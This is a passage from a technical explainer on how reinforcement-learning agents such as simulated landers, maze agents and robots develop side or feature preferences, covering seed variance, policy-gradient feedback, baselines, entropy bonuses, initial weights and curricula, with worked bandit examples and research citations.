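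Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most navigated as well as before. Because the agents mostly shared a preference in one test but split in the other, a claim that a training recipe is biased has to specify how the bias was measured.

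The way the agents receive colour seems to explain this. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one, and the reward favours neither. Against a black background, an agent that has learned to rely on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line.

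To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on mazes with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colour grid therefore explains much but not all of the apparent preference for colour over shape. It also doesn't explain why agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

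The backgrounds may explain why the agents agreed in one of the original tests but not in the other. The original textures were not equally bright in all three colours, and with black backgrounds the results for the red and green lines against the gem looked much more alike. This fits the simulated evolution, where an asymmetry in the set-up produced the shared lean and chance produced the differences between individuals. In a lander, a lean that appears seed after seed is therefore a good reason to check the simulator and the code.

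Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a dozen runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 512 agents would be absent from 82% of samples of 100 agents. The researchers found this agent by searching many measurements for oddities, but they measured its preference over 1,000 mazes, so it was not a chance result of the testing.

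### What the training history predicts

Later work found a good deal of order in agents' preferences, even though these results might suggest that they are mostly luck. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) varied the training recipe instead of the seed. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each with a different training history, to reach coloured shapes in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, 96 learned a second goal after the first, and the other 190 had histories that included a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

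The agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the favourite in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage tended to persist through the second, even when the new goal shared neither colour nor shape with the old one.

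To predict preferences from a training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It summarises an agent by a few hidden numbers, which give a value to each colour and shape. The value $v$ of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze is

$$P = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}.$$

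The method then simulates training by adjusting the hidden numbers to make the agent better at reaching its goal. A term that favours varied behaviour stops the goal's value from growing without limit.

As a simplification, suppose all values start at zero, each training stage raises the goal's value to 1.4, where the agent reaches the goal 80% of the time, and colour and shape share the increase equally. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are worth 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only 0.35 to red and 0.35 to cross. Red ends up at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, whereas training on red crosses alone would have given 0.7 for each. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in their real agents, where a feature that both goals shared became more valuable and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

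In the full method, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The method has 57 parameters, fitted to all 298 agents together. It predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on whether the calculation included episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 72% to 77%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so the order seems to matter much less than which goals the training included.

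This is good evidence that a recipe can give its agents predictable tendencies, but it doesn't measure how much agents trained the same way vary by chance, because each training history had only one seed. The 96 two-stage agents also began as copies of the 12 one-stage agents, so an accident in one first-stage run could reappear in all eight agents that started from it.

The same problem can arise with landers if someone further trains 12 copies of one pretrained network with different seeds, because all 12 may inherit that network's left bias. The sign test will then show a highly significant shared lean. If every future lander will start from that network, the lean is a property of the recipe. Otherwise it may be a single accident counted 12 times, and each test run should begin with fresh random weights.

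### Handedness in flies and ants

Biologists make the same distinction between individual and population bias. Inbred flies raised under the same conditions are a close parallel to agents that differ only in their seed. In *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila* (2015), Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort recorded the left and right turns of individual fruit flies. Some flies strongly favoured the left and others the right, even within inbred strains, and mating two left-biased flies did not produce left-biased offspring. In a 2014 preprint with the same title, they compared the spread of turning scores in hundreds of flies with the spread expected by chance. The dispersion test is based on the same idea.

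A follow-up showed that the spread between individuals can be inherited. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, tested about 110 flies from each of 159 inbred lines. They found no significant differences between the lines in average direction, but some lines contained many more strongly biased flies than others. When two lines with a wide spread were crossed, their offspring also had a wide spread, and the same held for narrow spreads. Training recipes could differ in the same way. Two recipes might both have a pooled share of 50%, but with a standard deviation between agents of 15 percentage points for the first and 3 for the second. The second would be much safer for anyone who can train only one agent.

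*Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that right turns averaged 49.6%, although these researchers had assumed that the average fly turns left and right equally often. Detecting such a small lean in landers as varied as those from the first recipe would take about 11,000 training runs. A tester can therefore show that a recipe's lean is smaller than some limit, but not that it is zero.

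An individual's bias can also change. Buchanan and colleagues reported that a fly's bias lasts for life, but *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* describes flies whose biases shifted over three weeks of repeated tests. A trained policy stays the same unless training resumes. Checkpoints from one training run may have different biases, but they still count as one agent.

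Ants provide an example of a shared turning bias. In *Ants show a leftward turning bias when exploring unknown nest sites*, Hunt, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2014) watched 89 ants from eight colonies enter an unfamiliar nest. *Asymmetric ommatidia count and behavioural lateralization in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* reports that 35 turned left, 19 turned right and the rest did neither. If the ants had no bias, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 4%. In a second experiment with a branching nest, 50 ants turned left at the second fork and 30 turned right. The tests treat each ant as independent, so the evidence is weaker if ants from the same colony tend to turn the same way.

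Hunt and colleagues removed each ant after one visit, so we can't tell from their data how strongly individual ants are biased. Every ant might turn left 65% of the time, or 65% of ants might always turn left and the rest always right. Recording only one landing from each of many agents would leave the same uncertainty about a training recipe. Since training usually takes far more compute than testing, it makes sense to record many landings from every agent to measure both the individual biases and the shared one.

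## Why training turns a small difference into a strong preference

In the previous section, one training recipe produced landers that leaned strongly in opposite directions, and another produced landers that all leaned the same way. Both patterns can come from the same property of policy-gradient methods such as PPO. When two actions earn the same reward and a worse action is also available, training strengthens the agent's preference for whichever of the two it already takes more often.

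### How the likelier side gains faster

The simplest setting is a bandit, a task with a single decision. For example, a lander might choose once per episode between landing on the left, landing on the right and a manoeuvre that ends in a crash. Either landing earns a reward of 1, and a crash earns 0.

The policy has one adjustable number for each option, called a logit and written $\eta_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

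$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\eta_j}.$$

The average reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, and an option's advantage $A_i = r_i - J$ is how much better it does than this average. Policy-gradient training moves each logit in the direction that raises $J$. Raising $\eta_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and reduces every other probability $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$, so

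$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J) = p_i A_i.$$

Each logit therefore grows at its probability times its advantage. The two landings have the same advantage, $A = 1 - J$, but the likelier one has the larger probability and gains faster. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_L}{p_R} = (p_L - p_R)\,A.$$

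As long as the agent sometimes crashes, $A$ is positive. A lead for the left then makes the ratio grow, which widens the lead.

Suppose that at the start of training the agent lands on the left 12% of the time, lands on the right 8% and crashes the other 80%. The average reward is 0.20.

| Option | Probability | Advantage | Growth of logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
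| Right | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 |
| Crash | 0.80 | −0.2 | −0.160 |

With a step size of 1, one update raises the success rate from 20% to about 24% and the left's share of landings from 60% to 60.8%. The shift in share is small, but every later update moves it in the same direction.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two options are equally good, one starts out more likely and a worse option exists, the ratio between the two options' probabilities never stops growing. The proof is for continuous training with exact gradients, which is the limit of many tiny steps and very large batches.

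### From 60:40 to 89:11

We can work out the eventual split without simulating the training, because two quantities stay constant. One is the sum of the logits, since their growth rates always add up to zero. The other is $e^{-\eta_L} - e^{-\eta_R}$. To see why, differentiate one of its terms:

$$\frac{d}{dt} e^{-\eta_i} = -e^{-\eta_i}\, p_i A_i = -\frac{A_i}{Z}.$$

The logit no longer appears, and the two landings have the same advantage, so both terms fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant.

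Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so the logits can start with a sum of zero. Here they are at the start and when the agent lands successfully 99% of the time:

| | Left | Right | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Logit at the start | −0.497 | −0.903 | 1.400 |
| Logit at 99% success | 2.207 | 0.070 | −2.277 |
| Probability at 99% success | 88.5% | 10.5% | 1% |

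Both rows of logits sum to zero and give about −0.82 for $e^{-\eta_L} - e^{-\eta_R}$. The left's share of landings has risen from 60% to about 89%, although the left never gave a higher reward than the right.

The same calculation gives the split at other success rates. The second column starts from a much smaller lead, also with 20% success.

| Success rate | Starting from 60:40 | Starting from 51:49 |
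| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60:40 | 51:49 |
| 50% | 65:35 | 52:48 |
| 80% | 72:28 | 53:47 |
| 90% | 77:23 | 53:47 |
| 99% | 89:11 | 57:43 |
| 99.9% | 96:4 | 65:35 |

Much of the growth in preference comes late in training, when the return has nearly levelled off. A 51:49 start leads only to a mild preference, so a strong one needs a larger initial lead, near-perfect success or some further cause. A lead that appears later also grows less. For example, a 60:40 split that first appears when the agent already lands 80% of the time reaches only 75:25 at 99% success.

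With exact gradients, the step size does not change the split at a given success rate, because a smaller step slows the growth of the preference and of success equally. Dividing all the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, does not change that split either, but it speeds up late training. At 99% success, the division raises a landing's advantage from 0.01 to about 0.1, so the split moves from 89:11 towards 96:4 in far fewer updates.

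Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether equally good options end up with fixed shares or one takes over completely. In this model, the left takes over. The sum of the logits is constant and the crash logit falls without limit, so the sum of the two landing logits must rise without limit. The right's logit stays below about 0.2 because $e^{-\eta_R}$ is always at least 0.82. The left's logit must therefore rise without limit, and its share of landings approaches 100%.

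### What depends on the algorithm, and on the tie

The extra factor of $p_i$ comes from ordinary gradient ascent on the logits. The natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change, cancels this factor. Each logit then grows at a rate equal to its reward $r_i$, so the left and right logits rise at the same rate because their rewards are equal. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the result is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which two equally fit types keep the same ratio. A policy that starts with a 60:40 split between left and right would keep that split until it reached 99.9% success, at least with exact gradients.

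Ordinary gradient ascent can favour the worse side for a while. If left landings earned 0.9 instead of 1 in the example, the left logit would still grow faster at first, at 0.085 compared with 0.065 for the right. In 2026 the research group Geodesic simulated a similar case, in which one method worked 80% of the time and another always worked. When the better method started out rare enough, the policy learned the worse one first and switched only after many more updates.

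Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, with exact gradients, the agent always switches to the better side eventually. If training ends before then, the agent will still prefer its worse side. When both sides are equally good, no switch is expected, and longer training only strengthens the agent's preference.

### An exactly even start

If the agent starts with a 10% chance of landing on the left and a 10% chance of landing on the right, $p_L - p_R$ is zero, so the log-ratio does not change. Exact gradients would keep the two probabilities equal. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled episodes, which usually contains unequal numbers of left and right landings. In a batch of ten episodes, the two counts differ 71% of the time.

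For example, a batch with two left landings, one right landing and seven crashes has an average reward of 0.3, so each landing has an estimated advantage of 0.7. The update uses each outcome's share of the batch in place of its probability, so the left logit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the right logit by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, both multiplied by the step size. The next batch comes from a policy that slightly prefers the left, and the mechanism above amplifies this preference.

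The size of these accidents is easy to estimate. In a batch of $N$ episodes with step size $\alpha$, a single update changes the log-ratio by a random amount with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\alpha A \sqrt{\frac{p_L + p_R}{N}}.$$

For a step size of 1 and a batch of ten, the standard deviation is 0.11, enough to turn an even split into 53:47. If all later updates followed the exact gradient, left would outnumber right by about two to one at 99% success. With a batch of 1,000, the standard deviation is a tenth as large.

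Smaller steps also help, because the agent needs more of them to make the same progress and their errors partly cancel. Over a given amount of progress, the variance of the accumulated error is proportional to $\alpha/N$, so halving the step size $\alpha$ reduces it about as much as doubling the batch size $N$.

Geodesic's simulations show this effect. They included 20 sampled runs in each of two settings, and every run started with the two best options equally likely. With small batches and large steps, the runs ended at widely scattered splits between the two options. With larger batches and smaller steps, the final splits were less scattered because the updates stayed closer to the exact gradient.

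*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compared equal and unequal starting probabilities, using GRPO on a small task with three correct answers. When the correct answers began in the ratio 4:2:1, the initially most likely one took over in all five seeds. When they began equally likely, one answer still took over in every seed, but the winner varied, with one answer winning three times and the other two once each. Five seeds are too few to show that all three had the same chance, but they show that the winner was not fixed in advance.

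This would explain the two recipes from the previous section. Chance determines which side each agent comes to prefer when the seeds start close to even, but if every seed starts with an advantage for the same side, whatever its source, the agents come to prefer that side.

### When nothing is worse

The feedback occurs only if the agent sometimes does something worse than landing. If it never crashes, then $J = 1$, both landings have an advantage of zero, and the expected update is zero however the policy splits its probability between them. Sampled updates may still move the policy, depending on the baseline.

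A baseline is a number $b$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before each update, which makes the update for the sampled action proportional to $r - b$. Subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged because its effects on individual updates average to zero. With one episode per update, a reward of 1 for either landing and no baseline, a left landing raises $\ln(p_L/p_R)$ by $2\alpha(1 - p_L)$, and a right landing lowers it by $2\alpha p_L$.

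At a 90:10 split with a step size of 0.1, nine landings in ten each add 0.02 to the log-ratio, and one in ten subtracts 0.18. The average change is zero, but the log-ratio still moves at random, and it moves more slowly when the split is lopsided. The typical change per update is 0.1 at an even split, 0.06 at 90:10 and 0.02 at 99:1. Once the policy strongly favors one side, it therefore changes slowly, so it will probably be strongly one-sided late in training.

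Population geneticists call the same kind of process genetic drift. The frequencies of two equally useful gene variants change by chance, and they change faster in small populations. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives an equation for this kind of process in bandits. The leading noise term is proportional to the square of the learning rate and to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of an action. The coefficient of this term depends on the baseline.

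In this example, a baseline of 1 makes $r - b$ zero, so every update is zero and the policy stops changing. Subtracting the average reward of the batch has the same effect when every episode has a reward of 1. A 70:30 split that developed earlier stays at 70:30, because no update moves it back toward even.

The lander's returns vary with the terrain and the initial push, so a baseline can't match each one exactly. Some drift remains, but the baseline removes most of it. Without a baseline, a safe landing with a return of 250 changes the policy 250 times as much as a reward of 1 would. Subtracting a baseline of 240 reduces this to 10 times as much.

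### Baselines and premature commitment

Baselines affect learning in more ways than by reducing the noise in gradient estimates, which is how researchers long explained them. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes variance. Both baselines in a pair produced the same variance, but the agents trained with them learned quite differently.

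The test used the natural policy gradient to train a policy on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially strongly preferred the worst option and chose the best less than 1% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline quickly settled on the option worth 0.7, while all of the runs with the high baseline reached the best option, though sometimes more slowly.

The difference comes from the sign of $r - b$, the reward minus the baseline. A low baseline makes $r - b$ positive for most actions, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries, even a poor choice. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes $r - b$ negative more often, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did and tries the alternatives.

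Committal behaviour is dangerous because the agent collects its own data. A bad update makes the agent choose a bad action more often, which leads to more bad updates and fewer chances to discover a better action. In a two-option bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, so that choosing even the zero-reward option made the agent more likely to choose it again. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the zero-reward option, with the highest percentage at the largest step size.

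*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains when such runs can recover. Without a baseline, a series of bad choices under the natural policy gradient makes the alternatives exponentially rare. The chances of trying one at each later step then add up to a finite total, so the agent may never try one again. If the baseline is the policy's current average reward, $r - b$ shrinks as the policy settles on one action. Each action's probability then falls no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ has no upper limit, so the agent keeps returning to every action and eventually finds the best one. The paper proves that this works even though the variance of the updates remains unbounded, so reduced variance cannot be the reason.

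*Small steps no more* (2025) later proved that, in bandits, the ordinary policy gradient never gets stuck on one action forever and converges to the best policy at any constant learning rate. But this guarantee concerns the limit of infinite training, and an agent can still spend a very long time on the wrong action.

These guarantees matter for a competence gap, where one side is worse. They don't determine which of two equally good sides an agent ends up with, since a policy that always lands on the left is already optimal. A good baseline reduces the random imbalances that the rich-get-richer effect would otherwise amplify, but it doesn't remove the effect itself, which is part of the expected update.

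### What an entropy bonus changes

Many algorithms also reward the policy for being unpredictable. They add $\beta H$ to the objective, where the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is largest when all the actions are equally likely, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The policy that maximises $J + \beta H$ has

$$p_i \propto e^{r_i/\beta},$$

so two options with equal rewards have equal probabilities. In the earlier example, any positive $\beta$ makes an even split the best outcome, and left and right no longer tie at every split.

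Training may still take a long time to reach an even split. With $\beta = 0.01$ and probabilities of 12%, 8% and 80%, the reward increases the log-ratio of left to right at a rate of 0.032, and the bonus adds another 0.0003. The bonus favours both landings because they are rare, but its effect also includes a factor of $p_i$, so it favours the left more. At 99% success and an 89:11 split, the bonus decreases the log-ratio at a rate of 0.0043, but the reward still increases it at 0.0078. The bonus outweighs the reward only once the success rate rises a little above 99.5%.

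Once crashes have practically disappeared, only the bonus still acts on the split:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_L}{p_R} = -2\beta\, p_L\, p_R \ln \frac{p_L}{p_R}.$$

The product $p_L p_R$ is very small when one side dominates, so the most lopsided policies recover most slowly. With $\beta = 0.01$, the log-ratio falls by 0.004 per update at 90:10 but by only 0.0009 at 99:1. Some training algorithms gradually reduce $\beta$ to zero, so a bias may still be there when the bonus is gone.

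The bonus also usually rewards variation in single actions rather than in whole approaches, so a lander can vary its throttle widely from moment to moment and still come down on the left every time. Bewley and Lawry's lander learned with such a bonus and still flew worse from one side.

### Practice makes the favoured side better

In the case described so far, left and right always earn the same reward, and the agent still develops a preference for one side. In a real task, the agent also has to learn how to land on each side, and it learns most about the side it visits most. This second feedback loop can turn the preference into a difference in skill between the two sides.

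*Physics of RL*, an essay on how language models might come to reason about their own rewards, describes a simple model of such a loop. An agent can take one of two approaches to a task, and its skill at each grows in proportion to how often it uses that approach. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. The same reasoning applies to a lander that starts out equally bad on both sides.

Suppose both sides start with a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), and every 200 attempts on a side double the odds of success there. The agent tries the left side in 60% of its first 1,000 episodes and 80% of the next 1,000.

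| After | Attempts on the left | Success on the left | Attempts on the right | Success on the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 episodes | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 1,000 episodes | 600 | 67% | 400 | 50% |
| 2,000 episodes | 1,400 | 97% | 600 | 67% |

After 1,000 episodes, this agent does better on the left by 17 percentage points. The environment is still symmetric, but training compares the two sides by how well the agent currently plays each one, and by that measure favouring the left is correct.

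The protections described above are much weaker when the options differ in reward. The natural policy gradient preserves the ratio between equal options, but it shifts probability from a worse option to a better one. An entropy bonus no longer makes an even split optimal. With a difference of 17 points, the formula $p_i \propto e^{r_i/\beta}$ gives the left about five times the probability of the right when $\beta = 0.1$, and more than ten million times when $\beta = 0.01$.

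The gap can close again if the agent keeps practising on the right, because the success rate on the left stops improving near 100%. In the example, another 1,000 attempts on the right would bring success there to 98%. An agent that attempts the right only once in 1,000 episodes would need a million episodes to make those 1,000 attempts.

The strength of this loop depends on how much choice the agent has. Half of the lander's initial pushes send it to each side, so it gets plenty of practice at the start of both approaches. But if it habitually crosses over before descending, it gets little practice at the final descent on the other side. Something similar may have happened to the box-climbing robot of Mittal and colleagues, which turned round rather than use the mirrored climb.

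Skill at one approach can also transfer to the other. *Physics of RL* assumes that it doesn't, but calls this assumption unrealistic. A neural network uses the same weights for both sides, so learning to brake on the left may also teach it to brake on the right. The gap between the two sides shrinks as more of the skill transfers.

### From toy models to real training

A lander makes hundreds of decisions per episode, and its network has no separate logit for "land on the left". An update that makes firing the left engine more likely in one state also changes the action probabilities in many others. In the version with continuous throttles, left and right are opposite ends of a scale rather than separate options. The derivation therefore explains how a bias can grow, but the 89:11 figure is not a forecast for any actual lander. Geodesic gives a similar warning about its own simulations, noting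 that other ways of representing the policy might behave differently.

The exact tie is another simplification, because during training left and right are equally good from a neutral state only if the agent then acts equally well on both sides. Small differences in skill will usually break the tie, and the two loops will operate at the same time.

Most of the evidence from larger networks comes from language models. Barzdukas and colleagues trained small language models to imitate a mixture of characters, each with its own rule for when to answer a question or refuse. In one experiment, every question was marked with a year. About 80% of the training examples came from a character that answered only questions marked 2024, 15% from one that answered those marked up to 2025, and 5% from one that answered those marked up to 2026. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only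 questions marked 2025, on which the last two characters earned the same reward.

The model improved on 2025 questions but still did poorly on 2026 ones, as we would expect if the more common character had displaced the other. From these starting shares, the bandit model predicts that the split between the two successful characters would go from 75:25 to about 97:3 by the time the success rate reached 99%. But the model would also have done poorly on 2026 questions if the split had stayed at 75:25, so the result is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

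Testing can also make a small difference look like a strong preference. Barzdukas and colleagues ran an experiment with two equally common characters, one of which refused every question in the reinforcement-learning stage. Accuracy should have doubled when the other character took over, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. They traced this to their test, which always took the model's most probable output and so magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. When they sampled outputs at random in a preliminary rerun, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%. Similarly, if a lander chooses left with probability 51% in a neutral state, a test that always takes the most likely action will record it choosing left 100% of the time.

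The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides evidence from a full-scale training run. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage in reward. If $L$ is the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's attempts, its equation is

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $g$ measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, and $\kappa\eta$ is a single learning constant for the training recipe. For a rare behaviour, the right-hand side is roughly frequency times advantage, as in the bandit. The report found that frequency and advantage together gave more accurate predictions than the starting frequency alone. This supports the growth law, but not specifically the claim that two equally rewarded behaviours move apart.

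Other theoretical papers derive related equations. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) groups a language model's answers into recurring types and describes a competition among the correct ones, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy version for different ways of carrying out the same strategy. Both start from simplified models of training, so their agreement is weaker support than a new experiment would be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several models and training set-ups.

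A direct test for the lander would need only copies of the policy saved throughout training, from many seeds. A tester would run each copy on mirrored pairs and record the success rate, the share of left landings and the return gap. If the preference grows while the return gap stays at zero, the agent is increasingly choosing the side it already favoured even though that side is no better, as in the bandit. If a return gap also appears, and is widest for the manoeuvres the agent practises least on its weaker side, the practice loop is probably contributing.

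## Where the first difference between the sides comes from

The feedback described in the previous section enlarges an existing difference between left and right. A lopsided simulator can create that initial difference, as we saw earlier. In a symmetric environment, it can come from the network's initial weights, the experience the agent happens to collect early on, or the order in which training introduces the parts of a task. A robot's body can also make one-sided behaviour easy to learn, although a symmetric body doesn't determine which side.

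### Random initial weights

An ordinary network treats left and right differently before any training, because nothing makes its random weights respect the mirror map. Suppose an untrained lander's score for the left engine minus its score for the right is

$$d(s) = 0.08 \times \text{height} - 0.06 \times \text{vertical speed} + \dots,$$

where the other terms are zero if the craft is centred, upright and not moving sideways. At height 1 and a vertical speed of −0.5, the difference is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. This state is neutral, so an equivariant policy would give exactly zero. The untrained lander instead chooses the left engine 53% of the time that it fires a side engine. Smaller weights would bring this closer to 50%.

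Across many seeds, though, random initial weights favour neither side. Programs usually draw them from a distribution centred on zero, so every initial network has an equally probable mirror image. We get the mirror image by reversing the signs of the weights on horizontal position and the other sign-changing inputs, swapping the weights on the two leg contacts, and swapping the outputs for the two side engines. If the rest of the training also treats the sides alike, every trained agent is as probable as its mirror image. Initial weights could therefore explain the six-to-six split among the 12 landers from one earlier recipe, but not why every lander from another leaned left.

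Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) describe a preference that may have come from initial weights in *From Vision to Decision*. They used PPO to train a simulated robot to reach any one of two or three targets. The network received the targets as a list whose order didn't affect the task, so swapping two entries was a symmetry, like a reflection. The robot should have gone to the nearest target, but under one policy it headed for whichever was second on the list. Other policies favoured the first or third.

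Wang and colleagues think that only the initial weights determined the favoured position, because training never corrected the preference. But a preference created by early experience could also have lasted. The mistake also added few steps, since the robot could cross the whole arena in about a dozen. When the researchers limited its speed, which made detours take longer, the preference partly disappeared after 2 million training steps.

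### A network that cannot be lopsided

Cart-pole allows an exact exception. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the mirror map reverses the sign of all four. Consider a network with two hidden layers that uses the tanh function and has no bias terms, the constants that a network normally adds in each layer (unrelated to directional bias):

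$$f(s) = W_3 \tanh\!\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 s)\big).$$

Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, negating the input negates the output of every layer, so $f(-s) = -f(s)$. If the output is the force on the cart, the mirrored state produces an equal force in the opposite direction, so the policy is equivariant. If the outputs are scores for "left" and "right", their difference changes sign and the two probabilities swap, so the policy is again equivariant. This is true for any weights, so neither unlucky initial weights nor uneven experience can make the policy favor one side.

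A nonzero bias term can break a policy's equivariance because it stays the same when the state changes sign. Many PPO programs start the bias terms at zero, in which case a tanh policy for cart-pole begins exactly equivariant and stops being so once training changes them. Subtracting a running average from the observations can have the same effect as a bias term. ReLU, another common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it doesn't carry the minus sign through.

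This trick doesn't work for the lander because its mirror map leaves the height unchanged. Reversing every sign would turn a craft above the ground into one below it. The trick also fails for networks that estimate values, even in cart-pole, because mirrored states have equal values and this network would give them opposite ones.

In the forum thread *Why is my DDPG agent converging to a state where it gets*, a user describes an agent that drove a simulated vehicle towards a target state but always settled slightly off it. Removing all the bias terms eliminated this offset in every run. Emmanouil Tzorakoleftherakis guessed in a 2024 reply that bias terms shift the output even when the errors are zero. That vehicle's mirror map doesn't reverse every sign either, so removing the bias terms guaranteed a zero output for a zero input but not equivariance. The agents without bias terms also performed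 worse than the user's best agent with them.

### Uneven experience early in training

An agent can also collect more experience on one side, even if episodes start equally often on both. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* how this can happen to a four-legged robot learning to walk in all directions.

In their example, 10,000 simulated robots train at once, half commanded to move left and half to move right. Suppose they first learn to stay upright when moving right. The 5,000 moving left soon fall and restart with random commands, which sends 2,500 of them right, for a total of 7,500. When the 2,500 still moving left fall, half of them also switch, and the total reaches 8,750. The network then learns mostly from robots moving right, so it improves faster in that direction.

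The imbalance has a limit, because Chang and colleagues also ended every episode after 15 seconds. Each restart is equally likely to go either way, so in the long run each side's share of the experience is proportional to the average length of its episodes:

$$\text{share on the right} = \frac{T_R}{T_R + T_L}.$$

If episodes last 15 seconds on the right and 3 on the left, 83% of the experience comes from the right. Once the left-moving robots can stay up for 10 seconds, the share falls to 60%.

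For the lander, it is harder to predict which side will supply more experience, because a crash shortens an episode, but missing the pad and shuffling back to it lengthens one.

The sign of this cause is a ratio of left to right samples that moves away from 1 before a difference in skill appears. Chang and colleagues recorded the ratio in five runs with different seeds, and it departed clearly from 1 as training went on. It departed less when they varied the robot's physical properties at random during training. (Anyone repeating this should average the logarithms of the ratios. Two runs with ratios of 2 and ½ are equally lopsided in opposite directions, but their plain average is 1.25.)

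Their physical robot was less stable on its left. With a second controller, trained on flat ground with a new seed, the robot withstood a pull to the left but fell when they pulled it to the right. A fixed flaw in the robot would have weakened the same side both times, so the reversal suggests that the weakness came from chance in training. But the training terrain also differed, and two controllers are only weak evidence.

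Chang and colleagues attribute the first difference between the sides partly to the computer's random numbers being pseudo-random rather than truly random. True randomness would not prevent the difference, because a finite number of fair coin tosses also usually gives unequal numbers of heads and tails.

### A curriculum that starts on one side

A curriculum is a sequence of training stages, usually from easy to hard. The box-climbing robot of Mittal and colleagues always faced the box in the first two stages of its curriculum. Once it could climb, a third stage started it at random angles. Every policy failed at first in this stage, and ordinary PPO recovered slowly. The turn before the climb, described earlier, let the robot reuse the one direction it had practised.

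When the robots started at random angles from the beginning, they learned to climb sideways, which didn't work on taller boxes.

The curriculum explains why the robot prefers to climb forwards, but not why it always leads with the same leg, because a box straight ahead favours neither leg. The cart-pole agent in the same study had no curriculum and still handled the two sides differently. The cube-pushing robot's curriculum only moved the target further away and favoured no direction, yet the robot typically pushed with just two of its legs and turned round to use them.

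If the curriculum caused the bias, agents trained from different seeds should mostly favour the side they practised first. For example, a lander might always start to the left of the pad in its first training stage, and 10 of 12 agents might later land better from the left. Starting the lander on the right in that stage should then make most new agents land better from the right. If most still land better from the left, the curriculum was not the cause.

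### Bodies and tasks that reward one-sided solutions

With some bodies, training easily settles on a lopsided local optimum, a movement that no small change improves even though a better one exists. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (Katayama, Koda and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot about 24 cm tall whose feet are very close together even in its default pose. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot overcorrected to keep its feet from colliding and developed an asymmetric, inefficient walk that could make it turn when it shouldn't.

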